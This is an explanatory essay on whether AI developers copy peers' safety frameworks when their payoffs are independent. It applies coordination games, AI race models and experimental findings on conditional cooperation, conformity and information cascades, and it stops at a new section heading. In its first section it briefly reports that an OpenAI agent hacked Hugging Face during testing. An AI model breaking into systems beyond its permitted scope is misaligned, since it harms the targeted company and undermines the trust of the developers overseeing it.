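# Whether AI developers copy peers' safety commitments when their own payoffs do not depend on peers

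## What does it mean to copy a rival's commitment when nothing depends on the rival?

Since 2023, most of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test those models for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with such a framework. The early frameworks were voluntary public commitments, since no law required them.

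AI developers' safety frameworks came out one after another, and they resemble each other. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar standards. That may well be right, but the order of publication alone can't establish it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Published company policies* page provides example drafts and offers to help developers write their own. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. So a developer that published after a rival might have followed the rival's example, taken the same advice, or kept a promise to governments.

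Newer cases have the same ambiguity. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the change echoes Anthropic's "constitution" for its models and came after an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Either Anthropic's example or the hack could have prompted the change.

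Even when one developer clearly influenced another, the influence still needs explaining. The usual explanation is strategic: a developer loses less, or gains more, from a safety measure when its rivals adopt it too. Would developers copy each other without that incentive?

### What there is to copy

A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer names capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then runs evaluations, tests meant to bring out everything the model can do, usually before release and often during training. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer must have tighter security around the model's weights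 (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and controls that stop users from misusing it. Many frameworks also state when the developer will halt release or development because these safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI applied its rules in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), judging that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

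The frameworks are only partly alike. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. A developer can copy a rival's document and leave out the expensive parts. These costs vary a lot. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, while Anthropic says it implemented its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at reasonable cost.

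### When a rival's choice changes the sums

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to adopt some measure. Adopting costs 3, and if neither adopts, both get 0.

Under payoff independence, a developer that adopts a safety measure gains 2, perhaps because the measure prevents some costly internal accidents. The developer also loses 1 by adopting it. Neither amount depends on what the rival does.

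With a shared benefit, each adoption brings *every* developer 2, say because it makes the public trust AI products in general a little more. A lone adopter still ends up at −1. If both adopt, each gains 4, loses 3 and ends up at 1. But a developer whose rival has adopted would end up at 2 by holding back. Adopting leaves it 1 worse off than holding back, as under payoff independence.

Under strategic interdependence, what a developer actually gains from adopting a commitment depends on whether its rival adopts it too. For example, the developer might gain 1 if the rival also adopts and lose 4 if it doesn't, perhaps because customers switch to a rival that ships faster.

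| Case | Rival holds back: payoff from adopting / holding back | Rival adopts: payoff from adopting / holding back | Net gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff independence | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 either way |
| Shared benefit | −1 / 0 | 1 / 2 | −1 either way |
| Strategic interdependence | −4 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −4, rising to 1 |

A developer that cares only about its own payoff, and knows these numbers, copies its rival only under strategic interdependence, and only if it thinks the rival is likely enough to follow through. If the probability that the rival will carry out the measure is $p$, adopting is worth $p - 4(1 - p) = 5p - 4$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. The developer would therefore not copy a published promise that it thought was 70% likely to be kept. The encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* attributes this kind of deadlock to uncertainty about what the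 other player will do rather than to a conflict of interest.

A rival's commitment can benefit a developer without making it more worthwhile for the developer to adopt the same commitment. With a shared benefit of this kind, the rival's adoption raises the developer's payoff from −1 to 1 if the developer adopts too, and from 0 to 2 if it holds back, so holding back is still better by 1. This is easy to mistake for strategic interdependence because in both cases the developer wants its rival to adopt, and everyone is better off if both do.

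Cooper and John (1988) drew this distinction in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, where they separated interactions between players' payoffs from interactions between their strategies to help explain unemployment. Write $V(e_i, e)$ for a player's payoff when it takes action $e_i$ and everyone else takes action $e$. There is a positive spillover if $\partial V / \partial e > 0$, meaning that the player gains when others do more. There is strategic complementarity if $\partial^2 V / \partial e_i \partial e > 0$, meaning that the *return to the player's own action* rises when others do more. The shared-benefit example has a spillover but no complementarity. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Coordination Failures*, likewise classify coordination problems by whether the effects on others are good or bad and, separately, by whether the strategies are complements or substitutes.

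A positive spillover can even discourage copying. Cooper and John analyse players who put effort into a public good that they all consume. If the amount of the good is the sum of their efforts, and each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a player has less reason to contribute when others contribute more. By the same logic, a developer might put less effort into safety as its rivals become safer.

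All of this assumes a single decision. If developers expect to keep reacting to each other for years, a self-interested developer might adopt a measure with a shared benefit because it expects its rival to drop the measure otherwise. Its payoff then depends on its rival in a way that it doesn't in the one-off example. Under payoff independence, no such threat works, because nothing the rival does later can help or hurt the developer. This makes payoff independence the clean test of whether developers copy for reasons other than money, as long as they already know the costs and benefits.

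A developer whose payoffs don't depend on its rivals might still copy their commitments through social learning or conformity. In social learning, a developer that doesn't know a safety measure's costs and benefits may take a rival's adoption as a sign that the measure is worth more than it had thought. Even a selfish developer might do this. In conformity, the developer prefers to act as its peers do.

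Experimental economists call people conditional cooperators if they contribute more when others contribute more. Thöni and Gächter (2015) point out in *Peer effects and social preferences in voluntary cooperation* that people who give more to a public good when their group gives more might be following their peers' example, or they might have social preferences, such as reciprocity (answering kindness with kindness at one's own expense) or inequality aversion (disliking earning more or less than others). When people's payoffs depend on each other, self-interest could also produce this pattern. Calling AI developers conditional cooperators therefore doesn't explain why they would match their peers' commitments.

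Thöni and Gächter use the term "peer effect" only for cases where one person's choice influences another's although no material link connects their payoffs. In their laboratory game, an employer pays two workers the same wage. Each worker picks an effort from 1 to 20, every unit above the first costs that worker 7, and neither worker's earnings depend on the other's effort. The workers are still indirectly connected because both efforts benefit the employer, and a worker who cares about the employer's income may care how hard the other one works. AI developers have a similar indirect connection through the public. Two companies could have entirely separate profits, and a company that valued public safety for its own sake might still find that a rival's adoption of a safety commitment changed how much good its own would do.

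### What links developers' payoffs in practice

Real developers' payoffs are probably never completely independent of what their rivals do. The most familiar link is competition for market position. A measure that delays a release or uses computing power hurts a developer more when its rivals don't bear the same burden, so the link should be much stronger for resource-intensive monitoring than for publishing a policy document.

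Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a fear among US developers and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. That fear differs slightly from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating *even if the other cooperates* (the shared-benefit row of the table). A developer in that position would exploit a rival's slowdown and have no reason to follow it. A developer that only fears slowing down alone is in the strategic-interdependence row, where a rival's credible first move might be enough to get it to slow down too. Axios quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," which fits either position.

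An accident at one developer can also harm the others by bringing distrust or regulation on all of them. There is little direct evidence that this motivates developers. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Concern about shared harm could explain these talks, but several other motives could explain them about as well.

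Whether shared harm gives a developer a reason to copy depends on how the developers' efforts combine. If each developer's precautions reduce the industry's risk by a fixed amount, a self-interested developer free-rides on the shared benefit. If one careless developer can undo everyone else's work, a developer benefits from taking precautions only when all the others do too. Cooper and John discuss a production process of this kind, in which output depends on the smallest contribution. If the benefit of 4 in the shared-benefit example arrived only when both developers adopted, a lone adopter would lose 3 and joint adopters would gain 1 each, so copying would be in a developer's own interest.

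The remaining link between a developer and its peers is that outsiders compare them. Customers and officials often can't tell how much safety is enough, but they can see what other developers do. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the voluntary commitments leading developers made with the White House in 2026 would help the public and the courts tell negligence from a blind spot in existing best practices after an accident. Best practice is largely what competent peers already do, so each new adopter can make a hold-out look more negligent. Officials also deal with developers as a group. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of a single document, so a company that had stayed out would have been conspicuous.

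This kind of judgement is easily mistaken for payoff independence. With the earlier payoff-independence numbers, a rival's adoption could lead a large customer to favour adopters, which would cost any hold-out 2. Adopting would still cost 3 and bring 2, so an observer who studied only the measure would find nothing that depends on the rival. But holding back would now yield −2 instead of 0, making adoption, at −1, the better choice. The rival's adoption changes only the payoff from holding back, so if every developer adopts, nobody sees the penalty.

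Copying to avoid a penalty can also look like conformity, since managers would probably describe both as keeping up with industry practice. One way to tell them apart is to look at measures that no outsider can observe. Outsiders cannot penalize a company over these measures, but a company that prefers to act like its peers could still copy them if it knew about them.

### What a first mover can expect

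If developers copy safety commitments only when their payoffs depend on their peers, a company that adopts a costly measure alone won't persuade rivals whose incentives stay the same. To spread the measure, it would have to change those rivals' payoffs, for instance through legislation, customer requirements, or an agreement that binds everyone at once. If developers also copy when their payoffs don't depend on their peers, a good example might be enough to move at least some rivals.

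Anthropic has appealed to both incentives and example. In its post on the third version of its policy, it describes a "race to the top" in which companies have incentives to strengthen their safeguards, which is a claim about payoffs. On the page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes its goal as offering an example that might inspire others, which requires no change in anyone's payoffs. More recently, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards them.

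The third version of Anthropic's policy separates the measures the company plans to take "regardless of what others do" from those it recommends to the whole industry. The accompanying post warns that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, which describes strategic interdependence. The plan to act regardless of others doesn't show that Anthropic's payoffs are independent of its rivals' choices, because a company can stick to such a plan even when those choices make it more expensive.

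Developers might copy a rival's retreat from a safety measure in the same ways that they copy its adoption. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, expresses hope that other companies will adopt the risk reports introduced in the new version, but also concern that they will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Under strategic interdependence they would hardly need an excuse, because when one developer drops a measure, the payoff of the developer that keeps it falls from 1 to −4. Under payoff independence, the remaining adopter loses 1 whether or not its rival retreats. It must have had some other reason to adopt the measure, and whether a rival's retreat weakens that reason depends on what the reason was.

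## What does each theory predict about copying?

Economists have several theories of why people copy each other, which differ on what happens when a peer's choice no longer affects one's own payoff. Some predict that copying stops, others that it continues as before, and a few that people do less when their peers do more. Nearly all of these theories describe individual people, so applying them to AI developers means treating a company as a single decision-maker with stable preferences, which is a big simplification.

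### Racing against a rival

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race between two players. A player that always works safely finishes in a set number of rounds. In each round, the players split a market in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize, and the players split it if they tie. A safe player pays a cost every round. An unsafe player avoids that cost and works faster, but it may lose everything it has earned in a disaster. The risk of disaster is proportional to the share of rounds it played unsafely.

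Some players in this model are always safe and some are always unsafe. A "conditionally safe" player starts safe and then copies its rival's choice from the previous round. Han and colleagues included this strategy because a safe player that saw its rival acting unsafely might do the same to avoid falling further behind. The model therefore assumes copying rather than deriving it, but it can still show when copying is advantageous.

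Take one set of values that they use: a race of 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, a market worth 4 a round, a safety cost of 1 a round, and an unsafe speed 1.5 times the safe speed. Suppose also that an always-unsafe player has a 70% chance of disaster and that no outsider catches it first. The average payoffs per round are then:

| Player's strategy | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
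|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 45.7 | 23.1 |

Two safe players finish together, so each gets half the prize, or 50 a round, plus 1 from the market after paying for safety. An unsafe player facing a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time and takes the whole prize. With its share of the market, it makes 152.4 a round, but it has only a 30% chance of keeping the money, so it averages about 45.7, less than the 51 it would get by being safe. Against an unsafe rival, the best reply is to be unsafe. The players are therefore strategically interdependent, and a self-interested developer that knew what its rival would do would match it.

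The rival's choice matters so much because a safe player can't win the prize against an unsafe one. The market alone wouldn't have this effect, because, leaving disasters aside, a player gains 1.4 from being unsafe for one round whatever its rival does.

In practice a developer has to guess whether its rival will be safe. If it thought both were equally likely, it would expect a payoff of 25.8 from being safe and 34.4 from being unsafe. It would have to be about 81% sure that its rival would be safe before being safe had the higher expected payoff, which is close to the 80% in the earlier two-developer example. Han and colleagues derive general thresholds for short races. If $p_r$ is the probability of disaster and $s$ is the unsafe speed, the players are better off all being safe when $p_r > 1 - 1/s$, but safe strategies only win out when $p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)$. With $s = 1.5$ the thresholds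 are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, players tend to end up unsafe even though they would all be better off if everyone were safe. This range is wider in races with more players, since one unsafe player is enough to take the prize from all the others.

Copying comes too late in a short race. A conditionally safe player facing an unsafe one loses a round before it reacts, and so loses the prize. Its average payoff is about 2 a round, compared with 0.6 for a player that stays safe and 23.1 for one that was unsafe from the start. Han and colleagues found that adding conditionally safe players to short races didn't change the conditions under which safety won out.

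In a long race, the prize for winning matters less than market earnings, and the threat of copying can encourage safety. If the race lasts a million rounds and the risk of disaster is 55%, a player facing a rival that always stays safe earns about 1.09 a round by being unsafe and just over 1 by being safe. Against a conditionally safe rival, being unsafe earns only about 0.91, so a selfish player does better to be safe.

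When payoffs are separate, each developer has its own market, worth 4 a round, and its own prize for finishing, no matter who finishes first. With 100 rounds and a 70% risk, a safe developer earns 4 − 1 + 100 = 103 a round and an unsafe one earns 0.3 × (4 + 150) = 46.2. Neither figure depends on the rival's move, so a self-interested developer stays safe even if its rival doesn't. At a 20% risk, being unsafe would earn 123.2, and the developer would be unsafe even if its rival were safe. A conditionally safe player could only lose by copying its rival, because it would sometimes copy the choice that earned it less. Its threat to copy an unsafe rival would also stop working, because the rival's earnings would no longer depend on what it did.

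*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which players can commit to safety before the start. The commitment takes effect only if both players agree to it. Players that commit sincerely are safe if the rival also commits and unsafe if it refuses, so they respond to the rival's promise, not its past conduct. Other players commit and then cheat, and others refuse to commit. Nobody punishes a player for being unsafe if it refused to commit, but a player that commits and then cheats can lose speed. In one version, the player that kept its word can cut the cheater's speed by 1 by giving up 0.3 of its own. The cheater slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, which puts the punisher ahead.

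Han and colleagues found that such commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every kind of short race they considered, whether the punishment came from the other player or an outside institution. They prefer these commitments to punishing all unsafe conduct because some risks are small enough that society gains from faster development.

AI developers' safety frameworks are much weaker than these commitments. A developer publishes its framework whether or not a rival agrees to do the same, and no rival can slow it down for breaking its commitments. The result therefore supports binding agreements more than one-sided promises. If each developer's payoff were independent of its rivals', a self-interested developer would have no reason to join even a binding agreement. Committing would burden it, its rivals' promises wouldn't benefit it, and slowing down a rival that cheated wouldn't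 bring it any closer to its own prize.

### Returning kindness

A reciprocal developer copies because its rival has done it a favour. In the theory of the economists Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, the size of a favour depends on what the other player could have done instead. Thöni and Gächter explain that the benchmark is the midpoint between the most and the least the other player could have let you earn. An action is kind if it leaves you above that midpoint and unkind if it leaves you below it.

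In the earlier shared-benefit example, adopting costs a developer 3 and brings every developer 2. A developer that holds back gets 2 if its rival adopts and 0 if the rival doesn't. The midpoint is 1, so the rival's adoption is kind by 1. A sufficiently reciprocal developer would adopt in return, lowering its own payoff by 1 and raising the rival's by 2, but wouldn't do so for a rival that held back. Reciprocity can therefore produce copying where one-off self-interest can't. Under strategic interdependence, reciprocity strengthens a motive to copy that even a selfish developer has. A developer that adopts gets 1 if its rival adopts and −4 if the rival doesn't, so the rival's adoption is kind by 2.5.

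Under payoff independence, the most and the least that a rival can give the developer are the same, so the rival can't be kind or unkind and the theory predicts no reaction. Thöni and Gächter get the same prediction from David Levine's theory, in which people care more about others who seem generous. Even if a developer learned that its rival was generous, it would have no way to reward the rival.

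Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory predicts no copying even when people are grateful to a third party. In Thöni and Gächter's wage game, a worker may work hard to thank the employer for a high wage. Under the theory, a co-worker's effort doesn't affect how much the worker wants to repay the employer, or what it costs to do so. By the same logic, a developer that adopted a safety measure in return for light regulation would adopt it whatever its rivals did.

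### Disliking unequal earnings

Inequality aversion gives the least tidy predictions. The standard version comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999. If player $i$ earns $x_i$ and there are $n$ players, the player's utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the player dislikes being behind each of the others, and $\beta$ measures how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that the player dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead ($\alpha \geq \beta$) and that $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

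Under payoff independence, two developers that compare themselves only with each other do not copy each other's commitments. With the earlier numbers, a rival that adopts ends up at −1. If the developer holds back, it earns 0 and is 1 ahead, so its utility is $-\beta$. If it adopts, both are at −1 and its utility is −1. Since $\beta$ is below 1, it holds back. It would copy only if it were willing to give up one unit of payoff purely to stop being one unit ahead. Thöni and Gächter make the same point about workers, who always choose the minimum effort if they have these preferences and compare themselves only with each other.

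Copying returns when the developers' payoffs are linked. Under strategic interdependence, a developer that holds back after its rival has adopted earns 0 while the rival earns −4, so its utility is $-4\beta$. Adopting gives 1, so it copies for any $\beta \geq 0$. With a shared benefit, holding back gives $2 - 3\beta$ and adopting gives 1, so the developer copies if $\beta$ is above one third.

Copying can also occur when peers' payoffs are separate, if both peers can help a third party. Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) use a wage game with this structure in *Peer Effects in Pro-Social Behavior*. An employer pays each of two employees a wage of 16 or 32. Employee 1 chooses an effort level from 1 to 4, and Employee 2 sees that choice before making their own. Each unit of effort earns the employer 10, and each unit above the first costs the employee 5. Neither employee's effort affects the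 other's earnings.

Suppose both get 32 and Employee 1 chooses the maximum effort of 4, which leaves her with 17. If Employee 2 chooses 3, she earns 22 and the employer earns 6. She is 5 ahead of her colleague and 16 ahead of the employer, so her utility is $22 - 10.5\beta$. If she chooses 4, she earns 17 and the employer earns 16, for a utility of $17 - 0.5\beta$. She prefers 4 if $\beta$ is above 0.5.

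Suppose Employee 1 chooses 1 and keeps 32. If Employee 2 also chooses 1, the employer ends up with −44 and Employee 2's utility is $32 - 38\beta$. Raising her effort to 2 would help the employer but leave Employee 2 with 5 less than her colleague, for a utility of $27 - 2.5\alpha - 30.5\beta$. This is better only if $7.5\beta > 5 + 2.5\alpha$, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out. So when both wages are high, an Employee 2 with $\beta$ above 0.5 matches her colleague's effort exactly, because she wants to help the employer, who is the poorest of the three, but not if it means ending up with less than her colleague.

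Thöni and Gächter apply the same utility function to their own wage game and find that a worker's effort can fall when a colleague's effort rises. The result differs because the games have different payoffs. In their main version, each unit of effort brings the employer 35 and costs the worker 7. Helping the employer costs so little that some workers exceed their colleague's effort and stop only when they earn the same as the employer. If the wage is 200 and the colleague's effort is $e_j$, they stop at an effort of $(607 - 35e_j)/42$. When the colleague's effort rises from 4 to 7, such a worker's effort falls from about 11 to about 9, because the employer needs less help. The slope is −35/42, or −0.83.

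A worker who minds being behind much more will still match the colleague. With $\beta = 0.6$, a worker with $\alpha = 0.6$ goes past the colleague and a worker with $\alpha = 2$ copies. The copying stops at an effort of about 8, where all three earn the same. Above that point, the reaction is negative for both workers.

More generally, a worker would do more than their colleague only if each unit of effort brings the employer more than twice what it costs the worker. In the game of Gächter and colleagues, the return is exactly twice the cost, so with equal high wages anyone who does more than the minimum must be copying. In Thöni and Gächter's game, the return is five times the cost, so a worker's effort could either rise or fall as their colleague's rises. Thöni and Gächter calculate that, under Fehr and Schmidt's estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, only 10% of people in that game would be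 the copying type.

For AI developers, the public would have to take the employer's place. A developer would need to dislike both being better off than the public and falling behind its rival. The comparison with a rival seems plausible, but it's harder to imagine a company comparing its profits with the public's welfare. And if a safety measure protects the public very cheaply, then under the theory a rival's adoption could reduce a developer's own effort.

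Plain altruism predicts this reduction more consistently. Suppose a developer cares about the public and its own profits, but not about who makes the public safer. When its rival does more, the public needs less help, so the developer can do less and keep more of its money. One standard model of altruism predicts that in Thöni and Gächter's game, each extra unit of effort from a colleague reduces the worker's own effort by 0.63 to 0.98 units, unless the worker's effort is already at the minimum or maximum.

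Gächter and colleagues also designed a game in which inequality aversion predicts that Employee 2 will not react to Employee 1's effort. Both employees choose an effort, and then a random draw decides whose wage and effort count. The other employee earns nothing. When Employee 2's choice counts, Employee 1 earns nothing regardless of effort, so inequality aversion gives Employee 2 no reason to match that effort. A norm about how hard people ought to work could still lead her to copy it, so the game can separate the two explanations.

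### Wanting to act like one's peers

Conformity needs neither a third party nor a link between payoffs. Let $a$ be a developer's own safety effort and $p$ the average effort of its peers, and suppose its utility is

$$U = ba - \frac{k}{2}a^2 - \frac{m}{2}(a - p)^2$$

The developer gets a benefit of $b$ from each unit of its own effort. The cost, $(k/2)a^2$, rises faster and faster as effort increases. The last term is the discomfort of differing from its peers, and $m$ measures how much the developer minds. Peers appear only in this last term, which isn't money, so the developer's payoff is still independent of theirs. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $b - ka - m(a - p) = 0$, and therefore

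$$a = \frac{b + mp}{k + m}$$

Let $b = 2$ and $k = 1$. A developer that ignores its peers ($m = 0$) chooses an effort of 2. With $m = 1$, it chooses 1 when its peers choose 0, and 3 when they choose 4. Each unit of change in the peers' average, up or down, moves the developer's effort by $m/(k + m)$, or half a unit. Conforming in either direction lowers its material payoff, from 2 at the effort it would choose alone to 1.5 at an effort of 1 or 3.

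Conformity on its own doesn't necessarily make a group safer. Suppose one developer would choose 2 alone and another would choose 4, because its $b$ is 4, and both have $k = m = 1$. After adjusting to each other, they settle at about 2.67 and 3.33. The average is 3, the same as without conformity. To raise the average by example, a first mover would have to care less about matching its peers than they care about matching it. If the more cautious developer had $m = 0$, it would stay at 4, the other would rise to 3, and the average would be 3.5.

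A strategic motive fits into the same formula. Suppose that peers' effort raises the return to the developer's own effort, so that the benefit is $(b + gp)a$. The best choice becomes

$$a = \frac{b + (m + g)p}{k + m}$$

A purely strategic developer with $m = 0$, $k = 1$ and $g = 0.5$ moves by half a unit for each unit of change in its peers' average, just like the conformist. So when payoffs depend on peers, we can't tell why a developer reacted from the strength of its reaction. When payoffs don't depend on peers, $g$ is zero, and in this model any reaction must come from conformity.

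Zafar (2009), in *An Experimental Investigation of Why Individuals Conform*, uses a similar penalty but divides the distance from the group by the spread of the group's choices, so a developer would feel more pressure to match rivals that all do roughly the same thing than rivals whose policies vary a lot. Zafar also gives an example that separates conformity from reciprocity. If others are contributing to a public good that benefits nobody, a conformist will contribute too, but a reciprocal person won't, because the contributions have done them no good. The clearest sign of conformity among AI developers would therefore be copying a safety measure that they all knew to be useless, although an outsider would struggle to establish what they knew.

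In Dirk Sliwka's model, which Thöni and Gächter apply to their game, conformists adopt whichever preferences they think are more common, selfish or fair. A rival's choice matters because it changes a conformist developer's guess about whether most developers are selfish or fair. The model predicts sudden switches, since one rival's retreat from a safety commitment could convince a developer that most of the industry is selfish.

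### Following a norm and earning respect

A developer might also copy because it believes that responsible companies ought to take certain precautions, but feels less bound to take them when others don't. In Raúl López-Pérez's model of norm following, players care about their earnings, but one that breaks a norm also suffers guilt or shame worth $\gamma r$, where $r$ is the number of players that haven't broken the norm so far and $\gamma$ measures how much the player minds. If obeying costs $C$, the player obeys as long as $\gamma r$ is at least $C$.

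In an example with three developers, each has $C = 5$ and $\gamma = 2$. At the start nobody has broken the norm, so each developer would feel guilt of 6 for breaking it, and they all obey. If one breaks it anyway, perhaps under pressure from investors, the guilt the other two would feel falls to 4, which is below $C$, so they both drop the measure.

The model doesn't predict that developers will also copy better behaviour. A developer with $\gamma = 1$, for which breaking the norm lowers utility by at most 3, breaks it even when everyone else obeys, so better behaviour by its rivals has no effect on it. Thöni and Gächter think this model best explains why people in their experiment copied their peers' worse behaviour but not their better behaviour.

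The asymmetry depends on an assumption that may not fit AI developers. In the model, everybody knows the norm from the beginning and a player that hasn't acted yet counts as obeying it, so players learn nothing new when a rival obeys. But nobody published safety frameworks before 2023. A developer that expected its rivals to do nothing would have started with a low $r$, and each new framework would have raised it. The same guilt could then produce upward copying while the norm was forming and downward copying once it was established.

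Concern for esteem can lead a developer to do more or less for safety, depending on what its rival does. Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson assume that people want others to think well of them, and that they value the good opinion of generous people more than that of selfish ones. If a rival's costly safety measure shows that it cares about the public, its respect becomes worth more, and a selfish company would spend more to fake the same concern. A developer that does care then has to do more to distinguish itself from selfish companies. If the rival turns out to be selfish, its respect is worth less and the developer can do less. In Thöni and Gächter's version of the model, only people who care about others react this way, while selfish people always choose the minimum.

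Concern for esteem can lead a developer to copy a rival only if the rival can see what the developer does. Zafar uses this requirement to distinguish concern about one's image from a simple preference for making the same choice as everyone else, which can operate in private. Many people read a published framework, but outsiders mostly can't see a developer's internal security practices, so a theory based on esteem predicts much less copying of those practices.

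### Learning from a rival's choice

Every theory so far assumes that developers know what a measure costs and achieves. Social learning matters only when they don't. Zafar cites 1992 work by Abhijit Banerjee, and by Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues, on how social learning can lead a whole group to ignore its members' private knowledge. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose a safety measure is equally likely to be good or bad. A developer that adopts it gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Each developer first runs a private test that gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. They then decide one after another whether to adopt the measure, seeing earlier developers' choices but not their test results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a developer follows its own test.

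Developer A has only its own test to go on, so it follows that. If A adopts the commitment, developer B can infer that A's test was favourable. B then adopts if its own test is also favourable. If B's test is unfavourable, the evidence is balanced, and B follows its own test and does not adopt. B's choice therefore reveals its test result as well.

Suppose both adopt and Developer C's test is unfavourable. C knows of two favourable results and one unfavourable one, so the probability that the measure is good is two-thirds, and C adopts despite its own test. C would also have adopted after a favourable test, so Developer D learns nothing from C's choice. D and every later developer are therefore in the same position as C. If twelve developers adopted in this way, all their decisions would rest on two tests.

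A cascade can settle on the wrong answer. Whatever the truth is, the first two tests are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, they cancel out, and the next developer is in the same position as the first. So a cascade is wrong one time in five. A developer that relied on its own test would be wrong more often, one time in three, but a wrong cascade leads many developers to make the same mistake. Cascades of holding back form in the same way.

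Better private information weakens this kind of copying. If Developer C's test were right 90% of the time, an unfavourable result would outweigh A's and B's adoptions, leaving only a 31% chance that the measure was good, so C would not adopt it. A conformist with the same test result would still have a reason to copy its peers. Publishing the test results would also weaken this copying, because later developers could use all of the evidence instead of guessing at it from two early decisions.

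A developer might also copy whichever rivals are earning the most, without asking why. In Han and colleagues' race model, a player compares its payoff with another player's and switches to the other's strategy with a probability that rises with how much more the other earns. At one strength of imitation used in their later model, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is how much more the other player earns. Developers could still copy this way if their payoffs did not depend on each other, but the process favours whatever is most profitable. If adopting a safety measure gives a developer a payoff of −1 and holding back gives it 0, an adopter that compares itself with a hold-out drops the measure 73% of the time, while a hold-out that compares itself with an adopter takes it up only 27% of the time.

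### What would tell the theories apart

Several of these motives could operate in the same company at once, and no single observation separates them all. Conformity and social learning both predict that a developer whose payoff does not depend on its rivals will still strengthen or weaken its commitments when they do. Their predictions differ only when the developer gets better information of its own. López-Pérez's version of norm following is distinctive because it predicts that developers will follow each other more readily in weakening commitments than in strengthening them.

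In the table, "needs an audience" means that others must be able to see the developer's own choice. "Separate payoffs" means that the developer's payoff does not depend on the other developer's choice, although both choices may still affect the public. The predictions are for a single decision, without threats of later retaliation.

| Motive | Reaction to a peer doing more | Equal upward and downward? | Needs an audience? | Survives better private information? | Survives separate payoffs? |
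|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest under strategic interdependence | Positive | Depends on the payoffs | No | Yes | No |
| Reciprocity | Positive if the peer's choice helps the developer | Not necessarily | No | Yes | No |
| Inequality aversion, comparing only with peers | Positive if payoffs are linked | Depends on the payoffs | No | Yes | No |
| Inequality aversion, comparing with the public too | Positive or negative | Yes, until all earn the same | No | Yes | Yes |
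| Altruism towards the public | Negative | Roughly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conformity | Positive | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norm following | Positive | No, mostly downward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concern for esteem | Positive | Both directions, not always equally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social learning | Positive | Yes, if both choices are equally informative | No | No, it weakens | Yes |

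## Do people copy peers in experiments where their payoffs are separate?

In a laboratory, experimenters can make each person's earnings independent of other people's choices and check whether people still copy each other. The subjects are mostly students and online workers playing for a few dollars, which is very different from a company deciding whether to delay a product. But the results show whether people copy without a strategic reason, and roughly how strongly.

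### The pattern to explain

In 2001 the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published an experiment that much later work on conditional cooperation builds on. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens, which they could keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every group member, including the giver, so giving a token cost the player 0.6 and earned the group 1.6 in total. Each player chose a single contribution, then filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. The table determined the contribution of one group member and the single choices determined those of the rest, so players had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

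About half of the players gave more when the others gave more. About a third gave nothing, no matter what the others did, and the rest followed other patterns or none.

Strategic self-interest doesn't explain this, because the players make only one decision and giving a token costs 0.6 tokens whether or not the others give, as in the earlier shared-benefit example with two developers. But the players' payoffs still depend on one another. If three groupmates give 10 tokens each and a player gives nothing, the player ends up with 32 tokens and each groupmate with 22. The contribution table looks the same whether a player who gives more in that situation is acting out of reciprocity, inequality aversion or conformity, or has misunderstood the game.

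### Watching a group that can't affect one's earnings

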